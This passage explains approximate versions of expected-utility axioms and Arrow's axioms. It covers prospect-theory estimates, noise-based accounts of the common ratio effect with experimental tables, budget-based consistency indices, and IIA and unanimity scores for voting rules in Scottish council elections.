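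Chambers and Echenique estimate the size of the departure using prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities before weighing outcomes by them. With parameters that George Wu and Richard Gonzalez estimated in 1996, the sure 3,000 has a utility of 75.4 and the 80% chance of 4,000 has 61.7. In the second choice, the 20% chance of 4,000 has a slightly higher utility than the 25% chance of 3,000, 22.13 against 21.96. Raising the chance of 3,000 from 25% to 27% lifts its utility to 23.11, so a change of 0.02 in one mixing probability is enough to reconcile the choices with independence. Under this model, even raising it to 25.3% would do so.

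As Chambers and Echenique acknowledge, the 0.02 covers only these four lotteries. The same model violates reduction by more on other lotteries, even with the same prizes. In the model, a sure 3,000 is as good as a 93.7% chance of 4,000, so a 70% chance of 3,000 should be worth 0.656, but in the model it is worth only 0.582. Someone whose preferences fit the model therefore needs a tolerance of at least 0.074, nearly four times as large.

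Chambers and Echenique also plot the model's distorted probabilities against the true ones. The largest gap is about 0.1, where the model treats an 83% chance as 73%. This gap is not the distance δ in their theorem either, because gambles between the best and worst prizes have no error on the theorem's scale.

### How much of the effect is noise

People often choose differently when they face the same choice twice, and this alone can produce a common ratio effect. Suppose someone maximises expected utility but makes a random error in each comparison. If a sure sum is better than a gamble by one unit of expected utility and the errors have a standard deviation of one unit, they pick the sure sum 84% of the time. Dividing both options' chances of winning by four cuts the advantage to a quarter of a unit. If the errors stay the same size, they pick the safer option only 60% of the time, although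 their preferences have not changed.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, show how much larger this effect can be in a mixed group. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the safer option, and always pick it in the first choice but guess in the second. The remaining third always pick the riskier option. The share choosing the safer option then falls from 67% to 33%. As long as nobody is more accurate in the second choice than in the first, the share can fall by at most half. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment it fell from 80% to 35%, which exceeds that limit by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

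To get around the problem, McGranaghan and colleagues asked 900 people online for valuations. In one task, participants stated what sure sum was as good as an 80% chance of $30. In the paired task, they stated what sum, received with a 20% chance, was as good as a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility the two answers are equal, while the common ratio effect makes the second higher. Other tasks fixed the smaller prize and asked for the larger one. The study covered five chances of winning the larger prize, from 10% to 90%, and three ratios (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6), and each participant saw only one ratio. Participants gave 4,500 pairs of answers of each kind.

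| What participants stated | Common ratio effect | No difference | Reverse effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller prize | 1,590 | 951 | 1,959 |
| The larger prize | 1,794 | 913 | 1,793 |

The reverse effect was therefore at least as common overall, and McGranaghan and colleagues concluded in their 2024 published version that people have no systematic preference of the kind Allais described. But the effect was more common than its reverse in problems similar to the classic one. With an 80% chance and a ratio of 0.2, 314 pairs of answers showed the effect and 183 the reverse.

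The valuations also cast doubt on using a fitted model to estimate ε. McGranaghan and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the valuations in which one option was certain, then used the fitted model to predict the others. The model predicted that the stated sum would rise by $3.15 to $8.63 in all 15 combinations of chance and ratio. The actual average changes ranged from a fall of $2.05 to a rise of $1.00.

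The same people also made ordinary choices, and the results depended on the sums offered. In one group, 65% preferred a sure $20 to an 80% chance of $30, but only 41% preferred a 20% chance of $20 to a 16% chance of $30. When the smaller prize was $8, the shares were 10% and 15%. Noise would produce this pattern, since errors move a large majority on either side towards an even split.

### Replies to the noise explanation

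Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test for choices, which counts a common ratio effect only if the majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one. If everyone has the same preference and errors are symmetric, noise can shrink a majority but not reverse it. Of the 143 experiments that Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues surveyed, 41% pass this test and 7% show a reverse switch. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, both figures are 10%.

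The stricter test can still mislead when preferences differ. In the mixed group above, the majority switches although everyone maximises expected utility apart from errors. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that choices from a whole population are informative only if people have some preferences in common. They also argue that allowing for every pattern of errors makes expected utility almost impossible to reject. When they simulated 10,000 experiments on people who follow prospect theory, the permissive criterion rejected expected utility in 3, and the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

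They also doubt valuations. Suppose someone's utility for a sum of money is its square root, and a lottery is worth 4 units to them, or $16. If an error adds or subtracts one unit, they state $25 or $9, which averages $17. With a ratio of 0.5, the utilities in the comparison are half as large but the error is the same, so it has twice the effect, and they state $36 or $4, which averages $20. The averages differ even though the underlying preferences fit expected utility exactly. Errors of this kind bias the averages towards a common ratio effect, so they cannot explain why the study did not find one. However, Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that other errors can produce any pair of averages. Counting how many people state a higher sum the second time avoids the problem with averages, but the result depends on how the errors in the two answers are correlated.

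Another reply uses repeated choices. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose from each of 18 pairs of lotteries 11 times, and timed every decision. For example, the students chose between a sure 16 francs and an 80% chance of 21, then between a 25% chance of 16 and a 20% chance of 21. The method relies on people deciding faster when one option is clearly better.

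Suppose a student picks the sure sum over the lottery in 8 of 11 repetitions. The method counts how often they picked each option within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If the sure sum has the higher count at every time, then within a very wide class of models, every model that fits the data gives it the higher utility, whatever the distribution of errors. If the three choices of the lottery were the quickest, the method is inconclusive. It was conclusive in almost 90% of cases, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that genuine reversals occurred quite often. This is good evidence that noise does not explain the whole effect. But the method finds only the direction of a preference, so it gives no value for ε.

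Both sides of the dispute agree that the effect depends on the lotteries. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities in a prospect theory model, and only 383 produced a reversal. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, collected valuations from 2,102 people for 20 combinations of probability and ratio. The common ratio effect grew as the ratio fell, and disappeared at the two largest ratios. They estimate that about half of the variation in valuations reflects real differences in preference and the rest is noise.

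The newer study also found that people like mixtures. For example, someone may prefer a sure $27 to a 90% chance of $35, yet like a mixture of the two better than either. The mixture gives $27 with probability 0.90, $35 with probability 0.09 and nothing otherwise. This preference violates betweenness, as Clara's enjoyment of uncertainty did. For such people, ε-independence fails for every ε, and only the theorem based on ε-reduction can apply.

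### A rough figure for the tolerance

One can estimate the breach of reduction from the valuations. Participants with a ratio of 0.6 valued a 50% chance of $30 at a sure $14.36 on average, and a 20% chance at $8.57. In the scaled-down task, a 60% chance of $12.32 matched a 30% chance of $30. Interpolating between the first two valuations makes a sure $12.32 worth about a 39% chance of $30. Under exact reduction, a 60% chance of $12.32 would then be worth about a 24% chance of $30, rather than the 30% chance it matched, so the breach is about 0.06.

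This is the largest of the 15 breaches that the average answers imply when the participants stated the smaller prize. It is in the opposite direction to the Allais pattern. The combination closest to the classic problem, an 80% chance with a ratio of 0.2, gives a breach of only 0.006.

If nobody breached reduction by more than 0.06, then with three prizes each person's utility would lie within 0.06 of an expected utility, and a person who chose by that expected utility would lose at most 0.12 in utility. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and measurements of individuals are unreliable. McGranaghan and colleagues measured each person's common ratio effect in two ways, once from the smaller prize and once from the larger. The correlation between the two measures was at most 0.32 for every combination of chance and ratio, and close to zero for several.

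### Measures based on budgets

Economists have measured inconsistency in choices from budgets for much longer. Suppose someone has $10 to spend on tickets that each pay $1 if a coin lands on the side named on the ticket. When heads tickets cost $1 and tails tickets cost $2, the person buys two heads and four tails. When the prices are swapped, they buy four heads and two tails. (These prices are far more than the tickets are worth, but only their ratio matters here.) Each time they spend $10, although the other combination would cost $8. If they prefer more tickets to fewer, no utility function can explain both purchases.

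Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency index for such cases in 1973. It is the largest fraction to which every budget can be shrunk so that no contradictions remain. In the example, once the budgets shrink to $8, neither purchase shows a strict preference, so the index is 0.8. One interpretation is that the buyer wastes up to 20% of the money. Hal Varian later developed the approach, and Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed counting the most choices one can keep without a contradiction.

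A perfect score on the index means that some utility function fits a person's choices, but it need not be an expected utility function. Someone who always spends their whole budget on tickets that pay if a coin lands heads is consistent and scores 1. But if the coin is fair and heads tickets cost twice as much as tails tickets, they could have bought twice as many tails tickets with the same chance of winning.

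Echenique and colleagues measure the distance from expected utility itself, assuming that people are risk-averse. A person who maximises expected utility buys tickets until the last dollar spent on each side of the coin brings the same expected utility. The buyer in the example has fewer tickets on the cheaper side. If the coin is fair, another ticket on that side is worth at least as much to a risk-averse person as one on the more expensive side, and it costs half as much. An expected-utility maximiser would make this purchase only after misperceiving the relative price by a factor of two, or thinking the more expensive side twice as likely as the other. The number e measures how much such distortion is needed to explain the data. In three large experiments, many subjects' choices were consistent with maximising some utility function, but not with maximising expected utility.

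In 2023, Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen also relaxed the conditions for the best purchase. According to Chambers and Echenique, de Clippel and Rozen accept a theory as consistent with the data if the relaxation it needs is small.

These measures differ in what they imply about a nearby utility. Chambers and Echenique note that work in Afriat's tradition has no theorem linking a small inconsistency to a nearby rational preference. That work relies on the intuition that large inconsistencies are hard to reconcile with rationality. The measure e has a theorem, but it covers only the observed choices. Only a limit on ε-reduction, which applies to every lottery, gives a nearby expected utility for all of them.

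Nitsch et al. (2022) found that current measures of individual rationality have low reliability, which they attribute mainly to small differences between people rather than large measurement errors. Such a measure can therefore describe a group fairly well without reliably showing which of its members are more consistent.

### Scores for voting rules

Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, score a voting rule on the ballots of a single election. To calculate the IIA score, they remove each candidate in turn and count the ballots again. If the rule satisfied IIA, the remaining candidates would stay in the same order. They add up the swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to restore the original order, divide by the largest possible total and subtract the result from 1.

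The unanimity score is based on the share of voters who agree with the rule's ranking of each pair of candidates. If M is the smallest of these shares, the score is 1 when M is at least one half, and M/(1−M) otherwise. The score is therefore 1 if the ranking reverses no majority preference, and 0 if it reverses a unanimous one.

The table shows both scores for the 2022 council election in Renfrewshire Ward 2, which had five candidates. It covers plurality, the Borda count, approval rules that give a point to each voter's top two or top three candidates, and the single transferable vote, which Scotland uses. The single transferable vote eliminates the weakest candidates one by one and transfers their votes.

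| Rule | Swaps (out of 30) | IIA score | Unanimity score | Smallest agreement M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | At least 50% |
| Top two | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | At least 50% |
| Top three | 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Plurality | 6 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 31% |
| Single transferable vote | 8 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 31% |

All five rules rank Cathy McEwan of the Scottish National Party first, and a majority prefers her to each of the other candidates. The rules differ on the lower places. Plurality and the single transferable vote put Kate Hughes of Labour last, although a majority prefers her to the Conservative, Dale Nelson.

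Sana and colleagues repeated this for 1,070 Scottish local elections between 2012 and 2022, most of which had six to nine candidates for three or four seats. The Borda count most often scored highest on both measures, and it also did best on artificial ballots. On unanimity, picking the top three did about as well as Borda, while plurality and the single transferable vote formed a separate group. Elections with more candidates tended to have higher IIA scores but more violations of majority preferences.

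The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single transferable vote, which is meant to elect a set of winners rather than rank all the candidates. Scottish voters also often rank only as many candidates as there are seats. Sana and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that stability and agreement with majorities can conflict with representing minorities.

They also restate Arrow's theorem in terms of the scores. A rule is a dictatorship exactly when, on every profile, its IIA score is 1 and its unanimity score is above 0, however slightly. Because the IIA score must be exactly 1, the restatement is equivalent to Arrow's original theorem and does not cover a rule whose IIA score is 0.99.

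A rule can also have a high average IIA score without being close to a dictatorship. Sana and colleagues describe a rule that follows every majority preference unless these form a cycle, in which case it ignores the narrowest ones until a ranking is possible. With three candidates and many voters whose rankings are random, cycles occur in 8.8% of profiles. In the other profiles, the rule's IIA score is 1, because removing a candidate does not affect the majority between the remaining two. In a cycle, one of the three possible removals changes the order of the remaining two, so the score is 2/3. The average is about 0.97, even though the rule treats all voters alike.

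### Limits from finite data

Estimating even a lower limit on the tolerance for lotteries requires accurate measurement. If each of the three indifferences in a test may be off by up to 0.05, a person who satisfies reduction exactly can appear to violate it by as much as 0.10.

Putting an upper limit on the gap between a lottery's value and its expected utility requires an assumption about the lotteries that nobody tested. Suppose that moving a probability of h from one prize to another never changes a lottery's value by more than 2h. With three prizes, there are 231 lotteries whose probabilities are all multiples of 5%. An experimenter could elicit a value for each and compare it with the lottery's expected utility. Moving a probability of at most 0.033 turns any other lottery into one of these, changing its value by at most 0.067 and its expected utility by at most 0.033. If the largest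 gap among the 231 lotteries is 0.06, the gap for any lottery is at most 0.16.

With ten prizes, the same grid would contain about 10 million lotteries. The assumption may also be false. In the prospect theory model that Chambers and Echenique use, lowering the chance of winning 3,000 from 100% to 99% reduces the lottery's value from 0.937 to 0.912, a drop 2.5 times as large as the change in probability. This ratio grows without limit as the change in probability shrinks toward zero.

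The theorems on rare cycles are easier to check against data, because they limit the share of profiles that produce cycles rather than the size of the largest breach. For any voting rule that satisfies IIA, one can draw random profiles and count the cycles. If 10,000 profiles produce none, the true share is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. Real elections cannot replace these draws, since voters do not pick their rankings at random. For lotteries, random sampling could show that large breaches are rare, but the theorem requires that there be none.
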